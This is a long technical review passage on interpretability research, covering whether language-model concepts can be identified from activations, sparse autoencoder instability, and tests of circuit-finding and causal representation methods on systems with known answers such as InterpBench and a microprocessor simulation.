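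Models usually have enough tokens. GPT-2 small, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 units. Exact agreement between the two models is much harder to achieve, and near-agreement may not be enough. If the token vectors differ by at most 0.01 along some direction, two models whose log-probabilities agree to within 0.01 can have activations that differ by 1 along that direction. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have very similar output distributions and still have dissimilar representations.

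The theorem also covers only the final layer. A middle layer could apply any reversible transformation without changing the model's predictions, as long as later layers undo it. The theorem therefore does not establish whether two models represent number in the same way at layer 6.

### From predictions to discrete concepts

Roeder's theorem relates two models to each other, not to concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, add concepts with a limited number of values, such as singular and plural. They assume that hidden concepts c produce both the context x and the next token y, so that the context helps to predict the token only through what it reveals about the concepts:

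p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

Combining this with the formula for the model's output, they derive

f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values given the context, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. With a single two-valued concept, the activation would move along one direction in proportion to the log-odds. If "The farmers" makes a plural subject 99% likely and "The farmer" makes it 1% likely, the log-odds are 4.6 and −4.6. "The sheep" should lie halfway between them if both numbers are equally likely. This would explain why a two-valued concept can have a direction, and why moving along that direction changes the model's predictions gradually.

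The result needs further conditions, some of which seem hard to meet. The context and the next token together must leave almost no doubt about any concept, which is unrealistic for something like sarcasm. The tokens used in the proof must also imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. That rules out using "know" and "knows" together, although they are the tokens that best reveal the subject's number. The matrix A depends on the same differences between tokens, so as those differences shrink, the part of the activation that reflects the concepts shrinks too, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks faster than that part.

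Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on Pythia, LLaMA and DeepSeek models, using word pairs for 27 two-valued concepts. For each concept, they computed the difference in activation between the two words of a pair and trained a linear probe. The theorem predicts that each probe's weights will align with the difference for its own concept and not with the differences for other concepts, and they roughly did. The lack of alignment with other concepts is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Liu and colleagues also looked for the single sparse-autoencoder direction that correlated best with each probe's output. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types of autoencoder they trained.

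### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

Even if every concept has a direction in the final layer, identical predictions do not determine the matrix M. Sparse autoencoders choose among the possible coordinates by preferring sparse ones, in the hope that only one set fits. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds. With dictionaries of about 131,000 directions for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of the directions appeared in both runs.

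The concepts recovered also depend on the size of the dictionary. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain some directions that smaller ones miss, and others that rearrange what the smaller ones already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a direction for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". All of these are reasonable concepts, so we can't identify the right dictionary by how interpretable its directions are.

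Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual directions. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, of which at most 64 could be active at once. The data came in the same order each time, so only the starting weights differed. A direction "reappears" in another run if that run contains a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They called a direction stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table gives results in per cent and includes other types of autoencoder that they trained on the same layer.

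| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on the sum of coefficients, about 62 active | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| Keeps the 32 largest coefficients | 86.2 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| Keeps the 64 largest | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| Keeps the 80 largest | 90.2 | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| Learned threshold for each direction, about 58 active | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |

In the main setting, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The most stable type, in the first row, reconstructs the activations least well. Its directions may also be wrong despite being stable, because its penalty can favour the same wrong axes in every run.

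The unstable directions were active less often than the stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable directions for every stable one. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic explanations of unstable directions mentioned substrings of words in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

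Although the unstable directions differed between runs, they occupied largely the same space. The top principal components of one run's unstable directions captured another run's unstable directions about as well as that run's own components did. A simulation shows how this can happen. It used activations built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The plane was also identifiable, but the individual directions inside it were not, since a direction learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

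In GPT-2, the evidence for a special region is less clear. The unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap substantially. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable direction arises in this way. Stability did distinguish a trained model from a random one more reliably than automatic explanations did. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable directions collapsed, while the explanations could still score well.

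### Filtering texts by concept

Other methods add evidence beyond sparsity. Rajendran and colleagues use filtered datasets and define a concept as a direction a in a hidden space. If the concept is formality, for example, all texts with formality b lie at points z where a · z = b. These points form an affine subspace, or flat slice, of the hidden space. A concept with several dimensions fixes several such values at once.

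In practice nobody can filter for an exact level of formality. The method therefore assumes that the filter measures the concept with Gaussian noise of variance σ². If p(z) is the distribution of all texts, a dataset filtered for value b has the distribution

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(−(a · z − b)² / 2σ²)

A classifier trained to tell filtered texts from unfiltered ones learns the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, which is −(a · z − b)²/2σ² plus a constant. If σ² = 1 and we filter once for formality 5 and once for formality 3, subtracting the second log-ratio from the first cancels the squared terms. The result is 2(a · z) − 8 plus a constant, which gives each text's formality, a · z, up to a shift and a rescaling.

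The algorithm does this for all the concepts together by training one network to separate every filtered dataset from the unfiltered one. The network's last layer has the quadratic form above. The concept directions must be linearly independent, and for any two concepts there must be a dataset that filters on the first but not the second. If every filter for formal reviews also selected positive ones, the method might not separate formality from positivity.

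On simulated data with 2 to 4 concepts in 3 to 8 hidden dimensions, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was between 0.86 and 0.98. The language-model experiment instead assumed that pretraining had already recovered the hidden space up to a linear map, and used labelled pairs of true and false answers to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model more truthful. Rajendran and colleagues justify steering with the mean difference by arguing that averaging over varied pairs cancels the differences unrelated to truth. They also tried a version that gives more weight to pairs resembling the current question.

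| Steering direction | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) | Change in the model's predictions (KL divergence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.7 | 0 |
| Random | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 28.8 | 0.27 |
| Weighted mean difference | 29.5 | 0.41 |

The gains are small and grow with the disturbance to the model, so the comparison doesn't show that the last method finds the best direction. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, because it uses only one labelled concept and no filtered datasets.

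### Learning from differences between texts

The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It maps the difference between the two texts' final-layer activations to a list of coordinates and back. Both maps are linear apart from a constant shift, so a coordinate can be negative when a concept decreases. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average sum of the coordinates' absolute values below a limit. After training, each column of the second map's matrix is a candidate steering vector, which a researcher can add to an activation to see how the text changes.

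The team compared it with standard sparse autoencoders, including GemmaScope, a set that Google DeepMind trained on a large body of general text. These are the MCC values for Gemma-2-2B:

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Supervised linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Words, two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
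| Words, two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The shift autoencoder has its largest advantage on correlated concepts, where standard autoencoders that the team trained from scratch scored 0.50 to 0.55, even worse than GemmaScope. The theory predicts this result, because two concepts can be correlated across texts and still change separately within pairs, and only the shift autoencoder learns from the changes within pairs. The dataset also suits the method unusually well, because only one concept changes in each pair. In the first two datasets, the same concept changes in every pair, so there is nothing to disentangle.

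The shift autoencoder's advantage is smaller on real text. For refusal, 0.62 against 0.61 is a tie, since the autoencoder's scores varied by about 0.04 between runs. On the biographies, they varied by 0.21, which is more than its lead. Supervised probes scored higher on all four real-text datasets but lower on the word datasets. The lower scores are odd, because a probe trained on the labels should predict them at least roughly as well as any linear coordinate found without them. The comparison on the word datasets may not be like for like.

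Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues then measured steering by the cosine similarity between a steered activation and the activation for the intended text. Higher MCC generally went with better steering. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while standard autoencoders did no better there than simple baselines. In a test of generated text, the team steered prompts about stereotypically male jobs towards female pronouns. The shift autoencoder's vector produced these pronouns at a lower steering strength than GemmaScope's, though strengths are comparable only if the vectors have the same length.

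Better recovery did not always mean better steering. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many coordinates as there are changing concepts. Nobody knows that number for real text, so the language-model experiments used as many coordinates as the activation has units. When the researchers varied the number of coordinates, autoencoders with more coordinates than concepts steered better, even though their MCC fell substantially. In this experiment, MCC was therefore a poor guide to which autoencoder would steer best. Perhaps a larger autoencoder offers more candidate vectors, one of which happens to lie close to the intended change.

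### Learning from changes in behaviour

A shift autoencoder may find concepts that have no effect on the behaviour a researcher cares about. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from the behaviour instead. In its running example, a language model predicts from a short biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. The answer is yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants it depends on gender. The answers fall into four classes, from a confident yes to a confident no, and depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

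The method assumes that the log-odds between any two classes are a weighted sum of the concepts. It also assumes that, for every concept, there are two classes between which changing that concept alone can move an input, while changing any other single concept can't. Gender does this for the two middle classes, and occupation does it for the two extremes. The algorithm has four parts:

1. Sort the model's responses into classes, for example by clustering its probability of saying yes.
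2. Train an encoder that reduces the final-layer activation to a few coordinates from which a linear classifier can predict the class.
3. For each pair of classes, learn a shift along a single coordinate. Sample several inputs from both classes and penalise only the mismatch of the pair that the shift fits best.
4. Require that the shifts together use every coordinate.

The second step recovers the concepts up to a linear map. The argument is the same as for next tokens, with classes in place of tokens, so recovering d concepts takes at least d + 1 classes. The third step selects the axes on which one coordinate accounts for the change between two classes.

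In simulations with two concepts, Goyal and colleagues report an MCC of 0.91 to 0.99 with the constraint on shifts and 0.60 to 0.81 for versions without it. With three concepts, the ranges were 0.89 to 0.94 and 0.65 to 0.86. The difference is larger on the other scores. In one setting, a version without the constraint had an MCC of 0.72 and perfect informativeness but a disentanglement of 0, which is almost exactly what a 45-degree rotation of two concepts would give.

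Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They clustered the probability of refusal into three classes, the minimum for two concepts, and learned two coordinates from harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only look harmful. Nobody knows the true concepts behind refusal, and the researchers say that nobody can verify their assumption in this case. Their training also uses only observations of the model, so confirming that the model uses a recovered concept would still require intervening on its activations.

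### Learning from the order of tokens

A standard sparse autoencoder treats the activation at each token as a separate example and ignores the order of the tokens. But some concepts last longer than others. In "The farmers near the clerk always know", the subject's grammatical number matters until the verb, while the current word changes at every step. Text therefore provides some of the temporal evidence that the theory can use.

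*Priors in time* splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a remainder that holds new information. The resulting autoencoder correctly parsed garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest the wrong structure, and identified the boundaries between events in a text. Existing autoencoders did poorly on both tasks. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such methods fix in advance which part of the representation carries slowly changing information, and proposes learning a timescale for each direction from data instead. As motivation, it shows that the past activity of an ordinary autoencoder's directions helps to reconstruct later activations, but only in natural sequences of text.

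Causal versions also learn which concepts affect which, both within a token and from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers have combined sparse autoencoders with such a model, proved a recovery theorem, and obtained good results on large synthetic datasets. They have also found plausible links between concepts in real activations, but have no known answer to check them against.

Evidence over time may be less useful for identifying the concepts that interest people most. It can fail to separate variables that persist equally, and sentiment and formality often both last for a whole document.

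### Where the assumptions are weakest

These methods mostly depend on models representing concepts linearly, and the evidence for that is mixed. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma et al., 2026) studied 28 contrasts between eight European languages in three models. For each contrast, the researchers averaged the differences between the models' output vectors for translated word pairs. Most contrasts had a consistent direction, though it was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. After correcting for the covariance of the vectors, they found that directions for contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Directions can be nearly perpendicular by chance in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers rely more on the exceptions, which followed the similarities between languages. Adding a direction to the activations shifted the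 odds between words as expected but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

Other concepts don't have a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two coordinates, and any rotation of the axes describes it equally well, so no method could identify one correct pair of axes. A theorem could at most guarantee that a method finds the plane containing the circle.

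The theorem also requires concepts to vary separately, so each concept must stay fixed in some pairs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that researchers can make pairs by sampling any two texts from a dataset. But two random texts almost never have exactly the same formality, so formality wouldn't meet this requirement. Grammatical number would stay fixed in many pairs, but the theorem already excludes it because it has only two values. The method may still work approximately, and the results on biographies suggest that it sometimes does, but the theorem's guarantee wouldn't explain why.

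The tests with known answers are also small. The simulations for filtered datasets and for changes in behaviour involved at most four concepts, and the clearest results for shift autoencoders come from single words with one or two concepts. A language model may represent many thousands, including ones that nobody has thought to label. A researcher can arrange for two or three concepts to vary separately, but among thousands, some will nearly always occur together, and the methods would treat them as one or mix them.

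### Is success on a task enough?

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability researchers should worry less about whether they have found the right internal variables. They propose choosing a measurable task on which success would be a step towards a real goal, and judging methods by how well they do on it. On this view, a vector that reliably makes a model more truthful is useful even if other vectors do the same, and a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations very well is still a failure if it doesn't help with anything.

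Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes on sparse-autoencoder coefficients and compared them with probes on ordinary activations in difficult conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. If the autoencoder's directions matched real concepts, they should have made these problems easier. The autoencoder probes sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

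In their position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. They regard this as equivalent to requiring identifiability. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. They think autoencoder probes have trouble with such text because the training data didn't determine which directions should carry over, which they consider a failure of identification. With a theorem, researchers would at least know which assumption to check and what sort of failure to expect if it is false.

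The point about alternative explanations seems right. The probing results are weaker support for it, because ordinary probes have no guarantee of identifiability either, and overall they did at least as well. Researchers can also test a method on new kinds of text without a theorem, though not on every kind in advance. A guarantee would be most valuable for the kinds they didn't anticipate, but it holds only if its assumptions do, and for a language model those are often as hard to check as the conclusion.

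Part of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether methods that recover known concepts more accurately also fail less often in new conditions, and experiments could settle that part. The shift autoencoder's transfer from occupations to household objects suggests that they do, but the larger autoencoders steered better with a lower MCC, which suggests that the relationship is loose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list a version of this question as open, namely whether stronger identifiability makes combining several interventions more reliable.

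## Testing the methods where the answer is known

Nobody can look up which concepts a large language model uses or where it represents them, so a method's mistakes on such a model may go unnoticed. Researchers can learn more about a method by first testing it on a system they built or already understand. If it misses things that are there or finds things that aren't, they have less reason to trust it on other systems.

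### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, nearly unchanged, in an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, so a computer could simulate it transistor by transistor. Three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so it covered only about ten seconds of each game starting up.

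Engineers know how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on particular parts of the chip. One part does arithmetic, and small stores called registers hold the results. The arithmetic part contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least some of this hierarchy.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

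| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, although each looks specific to Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Presumably one game happened to need each of them while starting up and the others didn't. The result would be unlikely to hold for a fourth game.

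For tuning curves, they counted how often each transistor had just switched on when the processor displayed a pixel, and plotted this against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arises because the games display brighter pixels at some stages than at others, and the processor does different work at those stages.

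They then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. One pattern closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real signals that an engineer would want to know about, but they don't reveal that the processor fetches, decodes and executes instructions. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and the matches they show are the best of 150 possible pairs.

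An analysis of information flow between regions of the chip correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that a processor differs from a brain in many ways, but argue that most of the differences should make the processor easier to understand. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can record and change everything. Their argument doesn't cover at least two differences. Single lesions do so much damage partly because the chip has few spare parts. More importantly, the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lies in the program stored in memory, so nobody could have located either game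 in the processor's transistors. A trained network has no separate program, because its weights determine what it does with an input.

The stimuli were also poor because each game mixes many operations. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Comparing two programs that differed only in whether they added two numbers, like two sentences that differ only in "farmer" and "farmers", might have located the adder quickly. Jonas and Kording avoided custom programs because neuroscientists have no equivalent for animals, but interpretability researchers can choose any input. The study is therefore better evidence against searching without a hypothesis than against using lesions or tuning curves in a well-designed experiment.

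Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using trained networks as a test system that more closely matches the brain. They perform complex tasks, roughly resemble biological networks, and allow perfect observation and manipulation. Lindsay and David Bau returned to the proposal in 2023. But nobody knows what algorithm a trained network uses either, so testing a tool on one can't by itself show whether the tool gave the right answer.

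### Networks built from a program

Tracr, a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in a small language whose operations correspond to ones a transformer can perform. One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A feed-forward step marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For "x a x b" the marks are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Because the weights are compiled from the program, researchers know exactly which components compute the fractions.

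The resulting networks are very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share a direction. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. Their training rewards three things:

1. The network gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. Swapping in a circuit component's activation from another input changes the answer as the same swap in the program would.
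3. Swapping in the activation of a component outside the circuit changes nothing.

The third condition rules out networks in which components outside the intended circuit can affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and one unit in the network does this correctly while two others add x and −x. The network meets the first two conditions because the extra units cancel out, but swapping either one alone changes the answer. In practice, components outside the circuit did affect the output when the third condition was omitted.

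InterpBench contains 86 such networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods that search for circuits, scoring each method by its AUROC for distinguishing true connections from false ones.

| Method | How it chooses | Compared with ACDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | Works back from the output, ablating connections and dropping those with little effect | |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates every connection's effect at once from gradients | Significantly worse |
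| The same with integrated gradients | Averages the gradients over ten intermediate points | No significant difference |
| Subnetwork probing, on components | Trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible | Significantly worse |
| Subnetwork probing, on connections | Trains a mask over connections | Significantly worse |

On InterpBench, a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score for the component version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, rated the two about equal. InterpBench's answers are more trustworthy than those circuits, but the way Gupta and colleagues built it may have influenced the ranking. Gradients in its networks are very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result, and small gradients could handicap methods that depend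 on them. Integrated gradients and ACDC did not differ significantly over 16 networks, but this doesn't establish Gupta and colleagues' claim that integrated gradients is "as good as" ACDC on these tasks.

Even in these tests, the known answers aren't perfectly reliable. Resample or mean ablation of components outside the circuits had almost no effect. Zero ablation of some of these components had a large effect, and in one network, ablating the median component outside the circuit this way changed the output on 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues take this partly as a sign that zero ablation is unreliable, but they also say the circuits may not be entirely correct.

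*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that needs less computation and compares it with both kinds of attribution patching on 16 InterpBench networks. The new method made as many errors as integrated gradients on 11 of them and differed by at most one connection on the rest. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors. So on these networks, a connection's absence from a discovered circuit is weaker evidence than its presence. That may not hold for ordinary models, because InterpBench's training leaves little activity outside the circuit for a method to pick up by mistake.

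Building more test cases is slow. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more candidates, and only 8 passed its checks. Researchers can also use known programs to test the step after location, which is working out what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives language-model agents the correct circuit and compares their explanation of each component with that component's role in the program.

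### When the score prefers the worse circuit

For an ordinary model there is no list of true connections, so researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely its output matches the full model's when they ablate everything else. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits. They started from ten InterpBench circuits and four published ones, and made alternatives of equal size by replacing some parts with others. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its whole output distribution with the model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. Both measurements used resample ablation. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the more faithful circuit gave the model's answer less often.

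| Task | Faithfulness with resample ablation | With mean ablation | With zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| InterpBench task 97 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| InterpBench task 93 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 70.1 |

On the greater-than task with zero ablation, the score ranked the better circuit higher about as often as chance would. When it ranked the worse circuit higher, that circuit matched on average 26 percentage points fewer answers than the better one.

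The low rates in the first column are hard to interpret. The two measures use different prompts and different aspects of the output, so they would sometimes disagree anyway. Resample ablation also has an advantage, because the comparison standard uses it too. But Geng and colleagues kept the circuits and the standard fixed across each row, so the increases come from the ablation method alone. They argue that ablation gives the circuit's own components unfamiliar inputs, and that circuits that happen to tolerate these inputs then score higher. They selected 100 wrong choices to test this, and restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of them.

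The problem also affects circuits that search methods produce. When circuits from four such methods were compared in pairs on the published tasks, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with resample ablation. Measuring overlap with a known circuit doesn't replace a behavioural test either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that two circuits can share most of their components and still differ in faithfulness.

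### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes whether exactly one of X and Y is true.

They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. For each of the 85 circuits that always gave the right answer, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates. Suppose a unit's activation is X + Y, which is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. The unit is an OR gate if we count everything above 0 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". A reading is valid only if each later gate's value follows from the earlier ones, which rules out many combinations. An average of 536 readings per circuit remained, or 45,543 in all.

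They also started from an algorithm and looked for units that carry out its steps. They tried only two algorithms, although they counted 56 formulas for this task. They found 159 ways to assign the steps to units with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. The network therefore implements both algorithms by the usual standard for causal abstraction.

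When they repeated this with larger hidden layers, the numbers grew quickly:

| Units per hidden layer | Median readings of circuits | Median placements of algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

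These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Some circuits may differ only by a connection that has very little effect, and the circuit test, unlike stricter tests, doesn't check whether the discarded parts mattered in the intact network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A large language model has far more units than these networks but also has to perform far more tasks, so it isn't clear whether it would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

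The result also limits what tests on a compiled network can show. The network's author knows one correct description of it, but a different description returned by a method might pass the same tests.

### Causal representation learning in a light tunnel

Most methods in causal representation learning have passed tests only on synthetic data that their developers generated to fit the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from a real device. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light sits at one end of a closed tunnel. The light passes through two rotating polarizers to a camera, and sensors along the way measure brightness and the polarizers' angles. The three color intensities and two polarizer angles are the hidden variables, and the images and sensor readings are the data.

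A network trained with labels could recover all five settings from the pictures, so the information was there. Gamella and colleagues also wrote a simulator without noise, to check whether a method failed because of the real device or for some other reason. They chose one method from each of three families and followed each one's assumptions about the hidden variables:

- Contrastive learning, the method of Buchholz and colleagues, compares ordinary data with data from interventions on one variable at a time. It received 60,000 pictures.
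- Multiview learning looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. The camera and the second angle sensor, for example, share only the second polarizer's angle.
- CITRIS uses sequences over time and knows which variable an intervention changed at each step.

| Method and score | Real tunnel | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive, MCC | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive, errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
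| CITRIS, average R² between a setting and its own coordinates | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS, highest R² between a setting and another's coordinates | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well in the simulation and failed on the real device. Its theory and code assume that the same settings always produce the same picture. But in the tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise, whose relative strength depends on the polarizers. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the noise makes it too hard to detect the interventions.

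The other two methods did about as badly without noise, so noise can't explain their failures. The multiview method recovered the lamp's colours but not the polarizer angles, even though the angle sensors measure them almost perfectly. Its image-processing part never learned to extract the angles. Turning both polarizers together leaves the brightness unchanged, so the separate angles show only in a halo of reflections at the picture's edge. The same architecture recovered them when trained with labels, which suggests that the problem was the training objective or procedure. CITRIS has many interacting parts, and Gamella and colleagues couldn't determine which one failed. They also left out a step that its inventors had used to select good models, because the step requires knowing the true variables.

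A theorem can therefore be correct and still help little if one assumption is slightly false or training doesn't reach the solution. The experiment covers three methods on one device, and the experimenters chose the causal relations among the hidden variables. It tests the assumptions about how hidden variables produce data, but not those about how real causes relate to one another.

### Recovery scores that mislead

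Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from a score even when they know the true variables. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built encoders by hand, so they knew exactly what each one recovered, and then scored them.

| What the encoder does | Score | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixes variables that are strongly correlated | MCC up to 0.97 | Too high |
| Keeps one of ten independent variables and drops the rest | MCC of 1 | Too high |
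| Spreads each variable over ten coordinates, from which it is fully recoverable | MCC of about 0.65 | Too low |
| Mixes all variables, with ten times as many coordinates as variables | Disentanglement of about 0.80 | Too high |
| Outputs random noise | MCC of 0.83 in one setting | Too high |

Correlation between concepts can raise MCC even when the encoder mixes them in the same way. Let c₁ be sentiment and c₂ formality, with equal variance, and suppose an encoder outputs c₁ + c₂ and c₁ + 2c₂. MCC is 0.80 if the concepts are independent but 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9, because any sum of two nearly identical variables resembles both. The 45-degree rotation is an exception. Its MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 because its second coordinate is the difference between the concepts.

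Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for encoders that mix concepts as the correlation between those concepts becomes extreme. The settings in the light tunnel were correlated, as concepts in text often are, so the contrastive method's MCC of 0.89 in the simulation may somewhat overstate how well it separated them.

Noise gets a high score because MCC picks the best match for each variable. With enough coordinates and few enough samples, one of them will correlate with any variable by chance. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues estimate the effect, up to a constant, as

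√(2 log m / n)

for m coordinates and n samples. For 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples this is about 0.2, which is far below 0.83, so the extreme value may not be typical. Scoring random noise with the same m and n costs almost nothing and gives the right baseline. In the earlier comparison of shift autoencoders with GemmaScope, this effect would favour GemmaScope, which has many more coordinates to choose from, so it can't explain why the shift autoencoder scored higher.

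R², the accuracy of a linear prediction of the true variables, was the most robust of the three common scores. But it doesn't distinguish separated variables from mixed ones, which is often what the test is meant to do. Researchers therefore need to choose a score that matches the ambiguity their theorem allows, and they often need more than one. The study covers constructed encoders and continuous variables, so it doesn't show how the scores behave for a two-valued concept such as grammatical number.

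### From built systems to large models

Gupta and colleagues regard passing InterpBench as a minimum requirement, since a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find one in a huge network. Gamella and colleagues similarly say that only failure on their device is truly informative. This seems roughly right if the test system has the properties the method relies on. Sparse autoencoders are designed for networks with many more concepts than units, and the InterpBench networks have only a few concepts, so Gupta and colleagues left autoencoders out. A gradient-based method that fails because the gradients in these networks are unusually small might do better on an ordinary model.

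Success on these tests is harder to generalise. To check how realistic InterpBench's networks are, Gupta and colleagues removed components from different networks according to ACDC's scores. InterpBench networks lost accuracy much as conventionally trained networks did, while compiled networks resembled the conventionally trained ones less closely. But all of these networks were small and performed only one task each. InterpBench's training also penalises any influence from outside the circuit, which discourages the backup components and partial cancellation that make ablation misleading in language models. A method that ablates one component at a time could get a perfect score on InterpBench and still miss half of a redundant mechanism in GPT-2.

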